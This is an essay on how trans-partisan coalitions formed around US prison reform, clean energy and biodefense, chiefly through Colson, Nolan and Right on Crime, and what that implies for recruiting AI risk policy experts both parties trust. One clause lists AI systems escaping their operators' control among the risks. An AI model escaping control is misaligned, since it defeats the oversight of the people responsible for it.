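# Cross-party policy coalitions in criminal justice, clean energy and biodefense, and their lessons for AI risk policy talent

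## What a cross-party policy coalition is and why AI policy wants one

A cross-party policy coalition is a group of politicians, advocates, experts and funders from both the Republican and Democratic sides who work for the same change in American law or government practice. Most bills need sixty of the hundred votes in the Senate, and one party rarely holds that many, so a campaign for a new federal law usually needs support from both parties. Since the 1970s, campaigners have built or tried to build such coalitions on prisons, clean energy and biological threats. People who worry about serious harms from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now want one for AI policy.

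In *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration*, a study for the think tank New America, Dagan and Teles (2015) distinguish two ways the parties can come to agree. Bipartisanship is agreement by compromise, usually brokered by party leaders or centrists. In 2015, for instance, the outgoing Republican Speaker of the House, John Boehner, and the Obama White House struck a two-year budget bargain after years of failed attempts. Trans-partisanship is agreement between committed partisans who reach the same policy from different principles, without compromising. Liberals came to favour fewer prisoners because they saw racism and profiteering in the system, while conservatives did so because they saw big government run amok and many of them believed that offenders could find redemption. The word "trans-partisanship" has stuck, although Heather Hurlburt, who directed New America's research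 on such coalitions, later admitted in an essay that New America (2017) reposted that it was "wincingly awkward".

A bipartisan deal also starts with centrists and works outward, whereas centrists are often the last to join a trans-partisan campaign. In *Prison Break*, their book on the same history, Dagan and Teles argue that people generally identify with a party first and then adopt its positions. If they are right, advertising a proposal as a compromise is a poor way to win support, because loyal members of each party will see the idea as only half theirs.

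The contrast is less sharp once somebody has to write a bill. In *Unlikely Allies in Prison Reform*, a briefing for scholars and advocates, Dagan and Teles warn that liberals may have to accept electronic monitoring and paternalistic rehabilitation programmes, and conservatives may have to accept much more public spending on parole. Trans-partisan allies still bargain over how to reach a goal, but only after each side has decided for its own reasons that it wants the goal.

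### Three fields and the people to persuade

The first of the three fields is prison growth. The American homicide rate doubled between 1960 and 1980, politicians of both parties competed to look tough on crime, and the country eventually had about 2.3 million people behind bars. Texas alone added more than 100,000 prison beds between 1987 and 2000. Reformers concluded that they needed to persuade conservatives. Liberal politicians had backed harsh laws largely because they feared losing elections, and reformers expected them to support reform once that fear eased. Conservative support also mattered because most offenders go to state prisons, and Republicans controlled many state governments. The libertarian magazine Reason noted in its review of *Prison Break* that, when it appeared, Republicans held almost twice as many governorships as Democrats and ran both the legislature and the executive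 in 23 states. The best-known effort to persuade conservatives was Right on Crime, a campaign in which prominent conservatives endorsed reform to other conservatives.

The clean-energy dispute concerns how far government should push the economy away from fossil fuels, and by what means. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Eight Republicans voted for it, and it died in the Senate the following summer. Lydia Bean and Teles, in *God and Climate*, describe how environmental funders had spent the preceding years looking for Republican support, partly because they expected Democrats from coal states to defect. The immediate audience was Republican members of Congress, who had to consider energy companies with a firm place in the party and primary voters who could end their careers. More recent groups on the right,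 such as ClearPath, which presents clean energy as a matter of innovation, make a different argument to much the same audience. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes right-of-centre organisations that make the case for cheap renewable power to conservative members of Congress and their voters.

Biodefense is the work of preventing, detecting and responding to dangerous outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. It gained urgency after letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. Neither party opposed preparedness on principle, so campaigners did not have to win over opponents as the prison reformers did, but they struggled to get attention. Health, agriculture, defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies share responsibility for biodefense, and funding tends to rise after an emergency and fall before the next one. Campaigners therefore had to persuade the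 White House, the agency heads and the members of Congress who write spending bills. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel of former officials and legislators from both parties, has directed its work at them since 2014. Covid-19 then turned masks, vaccines and the origin of the virus into partisan issues, which made the field more contentious.

### Who does the work

Besides elected politicians, these campaigns relied heavily on organisations that a newcomer to Washington may not be able to tell apart.

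A think tank employs researchers to analyze policy and develop proposals, and often has a known political leaning. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which runs Right on Crime, is a conservative think tank. An advocacy group works toward a particular result. Julie Stewart, for example, founded Families Against Mandatory Minimums in 1992 to change federal sentencing. Congressional staff brief members, draft bills and decide which outside experts get a meeting. They work for a member or a committee, and the people who hire them usually want someone from their own party, so these jobs are an early test of whether an expert has political trust as well as knowledge.

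Foundations supply much of the money. American tax law forbids charities from supporting candidates and limits their lobbying, and many charities restrict themselves more than the law requires. Hurlburt and Polimedio (2016), in *Can Transpartisan Coalitions Overcome Polarization?*, found that small nonprofits and philanthropies often regard even studying party politics as improper or off limits, and so meet opposition they could have foreseen. A new project without its own legal status may use a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that receives and administers its money. A policy fellowship pays an expert to work for a fixed period, commonly about a year, in a congressional office, an agency or a think tank. Several fellowships now place people in AI policy.

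### What AI policy is short of

Policy on AI risk needs people whom both parties will hire and believe. The risks include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and systems that escape their operators' control. Judging these risks takes technical skill, which many people learned at a handful of companies and research groups whose political reputations follow their former employees.

The federal government's AI testing office has had this problem. The Trump administration took over the US AI Safety Institute in 2025 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed out one director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to the AI developer Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, took over in April 2026 and resigned three months later. By November the office had another new name,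 no permanent leader and no newly published research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff were by then reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which raised doubts about their independence. Fall's resignation by itself proves little about party trust, since turnover can have many causes. Burns's removal is better evidence, because the reported objection was to his ties to Anthropic.

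Such associations may be getting riskier. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that allies of President Trump set out in September 2026 to make Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the face of AI "doomerism". A Democratic administration could likewise hold it against anyone that they had served under Trump, so having only Republican experts would not solve the problem.

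The shortage currently looks worse on the right. Leicht, in *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy*, argues that the left can fit AI into its existing commitments, such as regulation and suspicion of large technology firms, while right-wing AI policy is a new field with unresolved disputes. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, an essay that draws on conversations with Republican policymakers, calls for more genuine conservatives to explain the risks to lawmakers and advises against feigning allegiance. The essay reports only hints of progress from those conversations. Republicans may still be willing to listen. *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, written when repealing President Biden's executive order on AI was still a campaign commitment, argued that Republicans were far better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously.

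Discussion of all this tends to run together three goals that call for different work.

Winning votes means assembling a majority for one bill. The 2009 climate bill passed the House with the votes of eight Republicans, seven of them among the most liberal in their party, but the party as a whole did not shift toward climate action. Conservative voters were more hostile to climate action at the end of 2011 than in 2001.

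Persuading a party means changing what its members see as their own side's position, so that a legislator can vote for a measure without apologising for it. Prison reformers partly achieved this. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a network of conservative state legislators, promoted "three strikes" sentencing laws in the 1990s. By 2015 it was distributing model bills based on recommendations from the Pew Charitable Trusts, a centrist foundation that wanted fewer people in prison.

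Building a lasting supply of experts is slower and does not show up in roll-call votes. Prison reform is an awkward precedent here, because none of the leading conservative reformers was a specialist in sentencing or prisoner re-entry. They supplied trust and language, and others did the analysis. One of these analysts was Tony Fabelo, a Texas official whose job Governor Rick Perry eliminated in 2003 after Fabelo refused to go along with his criminal-justice policies. Fabelo then worked for the Council of State Governments, a bipartisan association of state officials, where he led the analysis behind the 2007 Texas reforms that Perry signed. Texas could still draw on Fabelo's expertise because an institution outside the state government employed him.

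AI policy could achieve any one of these goals without the others. A law that requires testing does little if the testing office cannot keep a director. A party that takes the danger of AI seriously but has no experts of its own will end up asking AI companies what to do.

### When the method works

Dagan and Teles called criminal justice a special case and did not expect cross-party cooperation like that on prisons to happen often. Their explanation of why it worked can be summarized as five conditions.

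A cross-party coalition can work only if no core constituency of either party is firmly opposed to the change. Police and prosecutors fought many of the prison reforms, but they are not as central to the Republican Party as the oil and mining industries or the anti-abortion movement.

The electoral stakes must be low. The stakes of criminal justice fell because crime began to decline in the early 1990s, terrorism replaced it as a public fear after 2001, and Republicans who already controlled the southern states no longer needed the issue to win there. Stakes can also rise again. Hurlburt and Polimedio's report describes a campaign that united progressives with Tea Party budget-cutters against Pentagon spending from 2011. Defence budgets fell for four years. Then the rise of the Islamic State and Russia's invasion of Ukraine made security an election issue again, and hawks in both parties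 restored much of the money.

The persuaders must be credible insiders. Charles Colson, the Nixon aide who went to prison over Watergate and came out an evangelical minister, could argue for gentler treatment of prisoners because conservatives trusted his opposition to abortion. This is called identity vouching, in which a trusted member of a political group assures the others that a position fits the group's values. Washington Monthly's *How Do You Get Ideologues to Change Their Minds* (2016) credits the phrase to Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale. A personal story of conversion also helped, since it countered the suspicion that the other side had bought the speaker.

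They must also be patient. Colson founded his prison ministry in 1976, and the Texas reforms came 31 years later. In 2012, Stewart said of her own campaign, "I didn't know I'd be here 21 years later."

Finally, they need outside help from people who stay in the background. Pew and other funders paid for advocacy and analysis that conservative donors would not yet support. They backed organisations with real ties to conservatives and let those organisations choose the wording and take the credit.

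These five conditions come from looking back at one large success that had all of them, so that case alone can't show which were necessary. Comparing it with other campaigns helps a little. Of the four campaigns Hurlburt and Polimedio examined, only criminal justice produced broad policy change. The other three were better at blocking existing policy than at replacing it.

Dagan and Teles's essay in the journal National Affairs, *Conservatives and Criminal Justice*, rules out the method for fiscal policy, abortion and the environment because core constituencies are too entrenched. The New America study adds that the method is unlikely to work for anything that needs more regulation, taxation or spending, and gives global warming as an example. The failure of the evangelical climate campaign of the 2000s fits this rule. The campaign had well-known pastors and foundation money, but Colson,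 the ideal insider on prisons, had already signed a declaration that free markets were the best stewards of the environment, and energy interests had more influence in the party than any prison lobby. However, the campaign had collapsed before Dagan and Teles wrote, and Teles co-wrote the study of it, so their exclusion of the environment describes a known failure as much as it predicts new ones. The later carbon-tax proposals and conservative energy groups are a fairer test of the theory.

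AI meets some of these conditions poorly. Mandatory testing of powerful models is regulation, so the warning about global warming applies to it. The electoral stakes may also be rising. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* cites a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which concern about AI exceeded excitement by three to one, and argues that candidates may soon have to address AI to win. But Dagan and Teles were describing what it takes for a party to change its position. A committee chairman can hire a good adviser on AI without such a change, so finding and placing experts may be less constrained than passing laws.

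## Evangelical prison reformers and the slow recruitment of conservative leaders

Two Republican politicians who went to prison, Charles Colson and Pat Nolan, largely started conservative prison reform. Each had spent years fighting for the party before he asked other conservatives to reconsider their views of prisoners.

### Colson's ministry

Colson joined President Nixon's White House staff at 38. In August 1973, as the Watergate scandal closed in on him, he visited a former client, who read him a chapter on pride from C. S. Lewis's *Mere Christianity*. *I Was in Prison and You Visited Me* (Nolan and Stirling, 2024) describes Colson sitting in his car afterward, crying too hard to drive. Nolan and Stirling say his new faith led him to drop his claim of innocence and plead guilty to obstruction of justice, knowing it meant prison. He served seven months.

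The timing looked convenient, and the press snickered, as the Los Angeles Times' *Charles Colson dies at 80; Watergate felon and prison reformer* (2012) reported. He won people over by how he spent the following years. He had promised the men he left behind that he would do something for them. Harold Hughes, a Democratic senator in Colson's prayer group, got him a meeting with Norman Carlson, the director of federal prisons. Colson asked to bring selected inmates to Washington to study Christianity so they could return and start prayer groups, and Carlson agreed on the spot. The first seminar took place in November 1975, and Colson and his colleagues formally organised Prison Fellowship in August 1976, according to the chronology in Wheaton College's *Prison Fellowship Ministries Records*. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Prison Fellowship* reports that Colson gave $77,000 of the first year's $85,000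 budget.

Many wardens and chaplains disliked the seminars. The warden at Oxford, Wisconsin, refused to let inmates travel and challenged the ministry to hold a workshop inside his prison instead. Colson could have asked Carlson to overrule the warden, but he accepted, and the workshop succeeded. This mattered politically because workshops inside prisons needed local people to keep coming back afterwards, not just the small staff that could run a course in Washington. Colson's memoir, *Born Again*, was by then a best-seller, and thousands of its readers offered to volunteer.

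Through prison ministries, churchgoers who had never met a criminal came to know several by name. Washington Monthly's *The Conservative War on Prisons* (2012) quotes Tony Perkins, president of the Family Research Council, a Christian conservative lobby, as saying that churches with these ministries had begun "rehumanizing the criminal". He compared this to what the anti-abortion movement had done for the unborn. Perkins is a more useful witness than an enthusiast would be because he had once worked as a prison guard and remained sceptical of jailhouse conversions.

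In 1983 Colson added a lobbying arm, Justice Fellowship. He was too busy running the ministry to give it much attention, and it languished for more than a decade.

### Nolan's conviction

Pat Nolan led the Republicans in the California Assembly from 1984 to 1988 and was a leading sponsor of the state's prison-building boom. In June 1988 he accepted two $5,000 cheques for Republican political committees from undercover FBI agents who said they wanted to open a shrimp-processing plant. Prosecutors charged him in 1993 with racketeering, extortion and other offences. Nolan maintained that he had done nothing corrupt, but feared a conviction at trial would keep him in prison until his young children were in their twenties. He pleaded guilty to one count of racketeering in exchange for a 33-month sentence and served 25 months, according to The Marshall Project's *How the Right got Religion on Justice*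 (2015).

Colson confessed a sin and spoke of redemption, while Nolan made a complaint about state power that any conservative could recognise. He believed that government agents had bullied his staff and piled up charges until he was afraid to face a jury. These became the two arguments that conservative reformers used for the next twenty years.

Nolan started lobbying before his release. In an article attacking President Clinton's 1994 crime bill, he asked conservatives why prison bureaucracies should behave any better than the tax authorities. The next year he used his telephone privileges to urge House Republicans to equalise the penalties for crack and powder cocaine. He says 34 of them agreed. But few Republicans at the time would risk looking softer on drugs than a Democrat, and by his account half of the 34 withdrew their support once Clinton's attorney general, Janet Reno, endorsed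 the harsher penalties for crack.

In 1996 Colson hired Nolan, whom he knew of through mutual Republican friends, to run Justice Fellowship. Nolan started with a constituency of about 50,000 Prison Fellowship volunteers and a couple of hundred thousand donors.

### From favours to a group

The only conservatives in Washington then questioning prison policy were a few libertarians, whom the rest of the movement thought eccentric. Nolan went instead to evangelicals who admired Prison Fellowship and to old friends from Young Americans for Freedom, a conservative youth organisation, and from Ronald Reagan's campaigns. He first asked them for advice. Then, as Dagan and Teles describe in National Affairs, he and Colson asked for small favours, such as a telephone call or a written endorsement of a particular bill. Nobody had to renounce a career of being tough on crime to help. But signing several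 letters ties a person's reputation to the cause, and many who began with small favours later made larger commitments.

After the 2004 election, two of these friends urged Nolan at a seminar in Richmond, Virginia, to bring the scattered critics together. He began hosting occasional off-the-record lunches for libertarians, social conservatives, legal scholars and opponents of taxes. David Keene, one of the two friends, said the group wanted to make reform respectable in the wider movement and to restrain conservatives who were tempted to exploit law and order.

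Keene ran the American Conservative Union and later the National Rifle Association. He had long thought that conservatives overreacted to what they saw as liberal sympathy for criminals. He also had a personal reason to care, because his son was serving ten years for a road-rage shooting. After the attacks of September 2001, he was also tracking the government's encroachments on civil liberties.

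Grover Norquist, the anti-tax campaigner, was harder to persuade. In 1993 he had advised conservatives to campaign on crime now that the Cold War could no longer win them votes. The waste of tax money drew him in, but it also mattered who raised the issue. "When Dave Keene would say, 'What about this?' I'm willing to listen," he said.

Edwin Meese had been Reagan's attorney general while the administration escalated the drug war. He objected to the spread of federal criminal law into matters he thought belonged elsewhere, and especially to treating minor regulatory breaches as felonies. He was also an early critic of mandatory minimum sentences for street crime.

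Newt Gingrich was the last of these leaders to support prison reform, around 2010. His 1994 Contract with America had promised more incarceration. He told the Marshall Project that he changed his mind because of the number of released prisoners who went back to prison, and he told a conference in 2015 that Colson and Nolan had been "absolutely central" in persuading him.

None of these men had to accept Colson's theology or one another's reasons. The recruiting compounded, since Norquist listened to Keene and others would later listen to Norquist. Such a chain would be hard to set up on purpose, because Nolan's friendships dated from decades before he had any interest in reform and had survived his felony conviction.

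### Bills with a moral appeal

Dagan and Teles report that, when the reformers had a choice, they picked issues for their emotional and political resonance. They did not start with sentence length, which was the main cause of the overcrowding they deplored and the subject most likely to frighten Republicans.

The first issue was prisoners' religious freedom. In 1996 Congress considered a measure to limit inmates' right to sue under the First Amendment. Many prosecutors wanted it to curb frivolous claims. Nolan replied with examples of wardens who denied kosher meals to Orthodox Jews and prisons that banned home-made crosses as gang attire. He brought John Ashcroft, a conservative Republican senator, and Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, together at a press conference, and the measure failed. The following year the Supreme Court struck down most of a federal law that protected religious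 practice in prisons. Prison Fellowship joined the campaign for a replacement, which passed in 2000. Evangelicals were used to trusting prison officials, but they found it easy to oppose wardens who interfered with inmates' religious practice.

Michael Horowitz, a veteran of the Reagan administration who wanted a cause that would show conservatives had a heart, next proposed a campaign against prison rape. Studies suggested that as many as one inmate in five had suffered sexual assault. Colson's direct-mail firm wanted to avoid the subject for fear of putting off donors. Horowitz drafted a bill to penalise states that failed to act and negotiated with a reluctant Justice Department, while Nolan lobbied Congress and Prison Fellowship's volunteers rallied conservatives. The Prison Rape Elimination Act passed both houses unanimously in 2003, with Kennedy and Jeff Sessions, a hard-line former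 prosecutor from Alabama, as its main Senate sponsors. According to Washington Monthly, the cause appealed to evangelicals partly because they disapproved of homosexuality.

The Prison Rape Elimination Act came nowhere near ending sexual abuse in prisons, as Nolan himself concedes. The Justice Department estimated that more than 209,000 prisoners were sexually abused in 2008, five years after the act passed. But the act did show that evangelicals would work with human-rights groups on an issue that was not strictly religious.

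The Second Chance Act was harder for conservatives to support, because it spent federal money on people who had committed crimes. It offers grants for programmes that help released prisoners settle back into their communities. Nolan told Washington Monthly that Prison Fellowship had lobbied for the idea before President George W. Bush backed it in his annual speech to Congress in January 2004. Bush signed the act in 2008.

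A dispute over public money for religious groups nearly stopped the bill from passing. Many of the organisations that help released prisoners are churches and ministries, and Bush was keen to fund their work. He had cited one of Colson's ministries as a model when he set up his office for faith-based programmes, according to Christianity Today. Liberals in the coalition objected to public funding of religion. The Washington office of the Open Society Institute, the liberal foundation of the financier George Soros, managed the alliance of left and right behind the bill and helped to broker a settlement. The act would not mention funding for faith-based programmes, so neither side had to vote for the other's view of church and state. The alliance also had no public name. "We never did anything in the name of the coalition," said its organiser, Gene Guerrero. A conservative group could therefore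 support the bill without its name appearing beside that of Soros's foundation.

### Conviction, falling crime and budgets

A sceptic could argue that the politics of crime changed for reasons unrelated to Colson and the other reformers. In 1994, 37 per cent of Americans named crime as the country's most important problem, and by 2012 only 2 per cent did. Politicians no longer gained much by being harsh, and prisons were expensive.

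The dates partly support the sceptic. Justice Fellowship achieved little during the twenty years that Colson preached while crime was a winning political issue. Its victories came after crime had begun to fall, and the early ones did not shorten anyone's sentence.

But falling crime could just as easily have strengthened conservatives' belief that prison works. Dagan and Teles (2013), in *Shifting the Culprit*, argue that a policy's results put pressure on politicians only once somebody interprets those results as good or bad. Colson and Nolan had an interpretation ready, and conservatives were willing to hear it from them. Lower crime probably explains the timing of the Republicans' shift better than its direction.

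Tight budgets explain less. *How Unlikely Allies Can Roll Back America's Prison Boom* (Dagan and Teles, 2014) points out that Texas passed its 2007 reforms while it had a healthy surplus. Norquist called the possible savings "pennies" beside the cost of pensions and health care, although he and the others at Nolan's lunches saw that the savings would appeal to state legislators. A wish to save money also can't explain the Second Chance Act, which cost money.

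This account relies heavily on what the reformers say about their own motives. Heather Schoenfeld, who studies criminal justice at Northwestern University, made that objection in her Washington Monthly review of *Prison Break*. She wrote that Dagan and Teles had mainly interviewed conservatives who already favoured reform, and that her own research in Florida suggested the new thinking had spread unevenly between states.

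### What ordinary evangelicals think

It is much less clear that ordinary evangelicals changed their minds. Prison Fellowship has commissioned surveys from the Barna Group, a Christian polling firm, only since 2017, so they can't show what evangelicals thought before Colson began. In the 2019 survey, 52 per cent of practising evangelicals strongly agreed that criminal justice should aim at restoration for everyone involved, against 35 per cent of all adults. But only 22 per cent said that their church had recently raised awareness of criminal justice, while 65 per cent said so of the sanctity of life. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Support Prison Reform in Theory, But Less in Practice* (2020) also reports that 81 per cent of practising evangelicals believed crime was rising, although it had fallen for some 25 years. Feeling safer therefore doesn't explain why evangelical voters might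 have stopped demanding harsh policies.

Two surveys later, the gap between Christians and everyone else looks small. The Barna Group's *Christian Viewpoints on Criminal Justice and the People It Impacts* (2025) reports that in September 2023, 89 per cent of practising Christians and 91 per cent of all adults agreed that people who have completed their punishment deserve a second chance. Practising Christians were slightly more likely to agree strongly, at 47 per cent against 44, but that was down from 55 per cent in an earlier survey in the series, described in Interrogating Justice's *Prison Fellowship Roundtable Optimistic on Criminal Justice Reform*. A prison ministry also paid for the poll, and agreement with such a mild statement is little evidence of whether somebody would accept shorter sentences.

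An older and more independent survey measures whether Americans think it is worse to convict an innocent person or to let a guilty one go free. Christianity Today (2021) reports that researchers compared four rounds of the survey between 1985 and 2016 and found no difference over time. They also found that belief in the literal truth of the Bible was associated with very different views of punishment among white and black Americans, so "evangelical opinion" may be too broad a category.

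The evidence fits a change of mind among leaders better than one among ordinary churchgoers. A change among leaders may have been enough, because politicians needed to know that Colson and the Family Research Council would defend them and that churchgoers would not punish them. Neither required churchgoers to care much about prisons.

### Objections to faith-based programmes

The main legal objection to Prison Fellowship's work was that governments were paying for religious conversion. A prisoner of another faith, or none, has little real choice if the best-equipped wing is a Christian one. Prison Fellowship's president, Mark Earley, answered questions about court challenges to its prisoner release programme in a 2006 interview with Moll for Christianity Today. That year a federal judge ruled that Iowa's funding of the programme violated the constitutional ban on establishing religion, and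 an appeals court upheld the core of the ruling in 2007.

The stories that made Colson and Nolan so persuasive to conservatives are also weak evidence about what works in a prison. Colson held that rehabilitation works only for inmates who volunteer for it, and Nolan and Stirling cite the many transformed lives they have seen as proof that the sceptics are wrong. But prisoners who sign up for months of Bible study may already be the ones most determined to change, so they could return to crime less often than other inmates even if the course did nothing. Personal testimony can't show whether the course or the prisoners' determination made the difference.

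### Thirty-four years

Prison Fellowship was 34 years old when the reformers launched Right on Crime, a national conservative campaign, in 2010. Over roughly the first 30 of those years, by Earley's figures, the number of incarcerated Americans rose from about 250,000 to 2.3 million. A foundation that reviewed its grants every few years would have had good reason to stop funding Justice Fellowship well before 1996. Colson did not depend on political results, because his donors and volunteers were supporting a ministry that had work to do in prisons whether or not Congress changed the law.

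## Right on Crime: conservatives endorsing reform to other conservatives

Right on Crime brought together the well-known conservative leaders whom Pat Nolan had gathered in Washington and the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank in Austin. The leaders had no staff in the state capitals, where legislatures set most prison policy. The foundation had a small staff working on crime and could point to a success in Texas.

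### From one post in Austin to a national campaign

The foundation had promoted free-market policy in Texas since 1989, but it had no programme on crime until Tim Dunn, a wealthy oilman, took an interest. Dunn had been listening to Charles Colson's radio broadcasts. National Affairs credits him with starting the foundation's work on criminal justice, and his donation paid for a new post.

In March 2005 the Texas Public Policy Foundation announced that Marc Levin would run its new Center for Effective Justice, according to the foundation's *TPPF Moves into Criminal Justice Issues*. Levin was an Austin lawyer three years out of law school who had clerked for a federal appeals judge and worked for the Texas Supreme Court. He had also been a state vice chairman of the Young Conservatives of Texas. The center's stated aims were to repair the harm done to victims, reduce repeat offending and keep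 down the cost to taxpayers; they did not include reducing the prison population.

Reformers on the other side quickly noticed Levin. The Texas reform blog Grits for Breakfast welcomed him in a 2005 post, *Conservative think tanks stepping up on Texas justice system*. The blogger complained that the case for tough policies had until then been made by lobbyists for prosecutors and police unions, who had an interest in locking people up, and thought a real small-government conservative might agree with the reformers about a good deal.

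Levin's work in the following years consisted of research, data analysis and testimony to legislators, as he told a House committee (Levin, 2015). After Texas chose treatment and supervision over new prisons in 2007, he also travelled to promote the state's example, speaking to fellow think-tank staff, legislators and pundits in Colorado, Ohio and South Carolina. Jerry Madden, the Republican who had chaired the Texas House Corrections Committee, made a similar tour that included North Dakota.

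By late 2010 Levin had a pitch suited to a budget crisis. He argued in Texas Tribune's *Marc Levin The TT Interview* (2010) that closing prisons could be the most cost-effective way to improve safety, and that legislators should want the greatest return on every dollar. He and his colleagues had spent that summer designing a national campaign, according to Vera Institute of Justice's *Marc Levin*.

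Right on Crime launched on 15 December 2010 in Washington, at the headquarters of Americans for Tax Reform, Grover Norquist's group. Norquist, Nolan and David Keene sat at a round table with Levin and Brooke Rollins, the foundation's president. Right on Crime counted about 45 journalists in the room and 38 people listening by phone. That day Nolan appeared on the Christian Broadcasting Network, Norquist on Fox Business and Edwin Meese on Hugh Hewitt's radio show. Over the next week Levin appeared on eight more radio programmes and stations. Most of this publicity was on outlets where conservatives already got their news.

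A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also attended and wrote approvingly about it. The representative noted that the timing was good because Republicans had just won new majorities in 19 state legislatures, and hundreds of incoming lawmakers had promised to cut spending. The next day, the representative joined Meese in supporting a change to House rules that would send any bill with criminal penalties to the Judiciary Committee.

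Sources disagree about when Right on Crime began. National Affairs dates the launch to 2012 in one passage and 2010 in another, and the campaign's own record of the event confirms 2010. But Right on Crime now says it was founded in Texas in 2007 and launched nationally three years later. The earlier date is hard to reconcile with Levin's biography, which describes him developing the initiative in 2010. It also places the 2007 Texas reforms, which the campaign lists among its victories, within the campaign's lifetime. That claim has some basis, because Levin's center did work on Texas policy at the time, but the credit belongs to the center and its many allies.

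### The Statement of Principles

The centrepiece of Right on Crime's launch was its *Statement of Principles*, a declaration of about a page. It opens by endorsing constitutionally limited government, transparency, individual liberty, personal responsibility and free enterprise, then affirms that public safety is a core responsibility of government. Conservative readers would probably agree with all of this before they reached any mention of prisons.

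The argument is that conservatives have been inconsistent. They insist that government services produce the best results at the lowest cost, but have applied this test less strictly to criminal justice than to other programmes. Corrections has become the second fastest growing part of state budgets, after Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Conservatives who are tough on crime must therefore also be "tough on criminal justice spending". Prison remains essential for dangerous and career criminals, but it can harden low-risk offenders and so leave the public less safe.

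This argument treats prisons as another government agency. Anyone who already distrusts agencies that ask for more money after failing can distrust a prison system whose inmates keep coming back for the same reason. On this view, conservatives had a sound principle and overlooked applying it to prisons, so a legislator who voted for new prisons in the 1990s can support reform without embarrassment.

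Six principles put this into practice:

1. The justice system should have performance measures, including crime rates, reoffending and cost.
2. Victims, the public and taxpayers are its "consumers", and a punishment should give priority to the victim's idea of justice, public safety and the offender's risk of future crime.
3. Prisons, probation and parole should emphasise work, restitution and treatment as well as safety.
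4. Families, charities and religious groups should help to reform offenders who are willing to change.
5. Incentives should reward good results, so that the system stops growing when it fails.
6. Criminal law should cover only conduct that is blameworthy or dangerous, and government should not use it to expand its power over the economy.

The statement sets no target for the number of prisoners, takes no position on mandatory minimum sentences, drug laws or the death penalty, and does not mention race. Signing it commits nobody to any particular bill, which helps explain how people who disagreed about much of criminal justice could all sign it. For the same reason, a long list of signatures is weak evidence that the signatories would support a difficult vote.

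The campaign also distanced itself from the left. According to Ballotpedia's *Right on Crime*, the campaign's website blamed liberals' "misguided ideas" for the state of the justice system and accused liberals of blaming crime on society instead of on the criminal. This account is incomplete, since Republicans had campaigned for the prison boom, but it made clear to conservative readers that they could support reform without changing sides.

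### Names, Texas and the state think tanks

Nolan recruited the prominent signatories, whom opponents could not plausibly call soft on crime. Their support also made it harder to portray reform as a liberal scheme. Meese had been Reagan's attorney general. William Bennett, who signed in the first week, had directed national drug policy under the first President Bush. Asa Hutchinson had run the Drug Enforcement Administration. George Kelling, another early signatory, had co-written the "Broken Windows" article, which provided the intellectual case for policing minor disorder.

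Among the other signatories, Norquist appealed to people who cared about taxes, Tony Perkins and Ralph Reed to religious conservatives, and Newt Gingrich to Republicans who remembered the party winning Congress in 1994. A Republican legislator would probably find someone on the list whose judgement he already trusted.

Texas showed that reform was safe to try, which the names alone could not do, however impressive they were. It executed more people than any other state and had been a leader in building prisons, so other states could hardly put its change of course down to squeamishness. The two men who told the story were also well suited to telling it. Madden opposed abortion and gay marriage and had sponsored a bill requiring textbooks to present the United States as having overcome its mistakes. A visiting Republican with that record could describe what his state had done, what it had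 cost and how he had survived politically.

After Madden went home, someone in Atlanta or Jackson still had to find a sponsor for the bill, testify at the hearing and answer the sheriff's objections. State think tanks were suited to this work. The Texas foundation belonged to the State Policy Network, an alliance of such groups, and Levin recruited colleagues at its meetings. Of the 62 signatories on a list that Right on Crime printed some time after Colson's death in 2012, 18 came from single-state policy groups, covering 17 states in all. They were probably more useful in committee hearings than Gingrich, though he was much more famous.

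National Affairs also credits the American Legislative Exchange Council, the network of conservative state legislators, with a similar role. Many state legislators have little staff, and the council tells them the conservative position on an issue. One of its officers signed the statement.

### How identity vouching works

The signatories' main contribution was identity vouching, which Colson had already practised among evangelicals. *Conservatives Against Incarceration*, Reason's review of *Prison Break*, describes its effect on listeners, who become willing to consider an unorthodox idea once a leader or organisation they trust has taken it up.

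A Republican state legislator who hears a proposal to send fewer drug offenders to prison might doubt that it will work, and he lacks the time and training to check. He might also strongly suspect that it isn't the sort of thing his side supports, because for thirty years it wasn't. Meese's signature is almost no evidence that the proposal will work, but it removes much of the legislator's doubt about whether his side supports it. He can also point to the signature if a primary opponent attacks him over the vote.

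The assurance persuades conservatives only because the person giving it earned their trust on other subjects. Norquist's authority on prisons came from his work on taxes. A liberal criminologist could not give the same assurance, despite knowing far more about sentencing.

The recruitment of L. Brent Bozell, a veteran conservative commentator, illustrates this process. When he signed, Right on Crime published praise from two earlier signatories. One of them, former Virginia attorney general Ken Cuccinelli, appealed to identity rather than evidence about prisons when he called reform "critically important to who we are as conservatives". Bozell spoke of policies that "rightly belong to conservatives".

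Liberals arranged some of these endorsements themselves. In 2010 the Constitution Project, a nonprofit founded by the liberal activist Virginia Sloan, wrote to Republican candidates for governor, advising them against tough-on-crime rhetoric and offering technical help. Nolan and Keene endorsed the letter. Sloan said that such conservatives "could open doors that liberals couldn't open".

The review in Reason argues that Dagan and Teles explain how conservatives turned against mass incarceration much better than they explain why, and that without other pressures, the prominent conservatives who vouched for reform would have produced little beyond speeches. Prisons were expensive and often failed. Drug laws had also begun to catch more of the Republicans' own constituents, which may have made legislators more lenient. Between 2000 and 2009, the incarceration rate fell steeply for African Americans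 and rose for white Americans, especially white women, which the review links mainly to mandatory sentences for methamphetamine.

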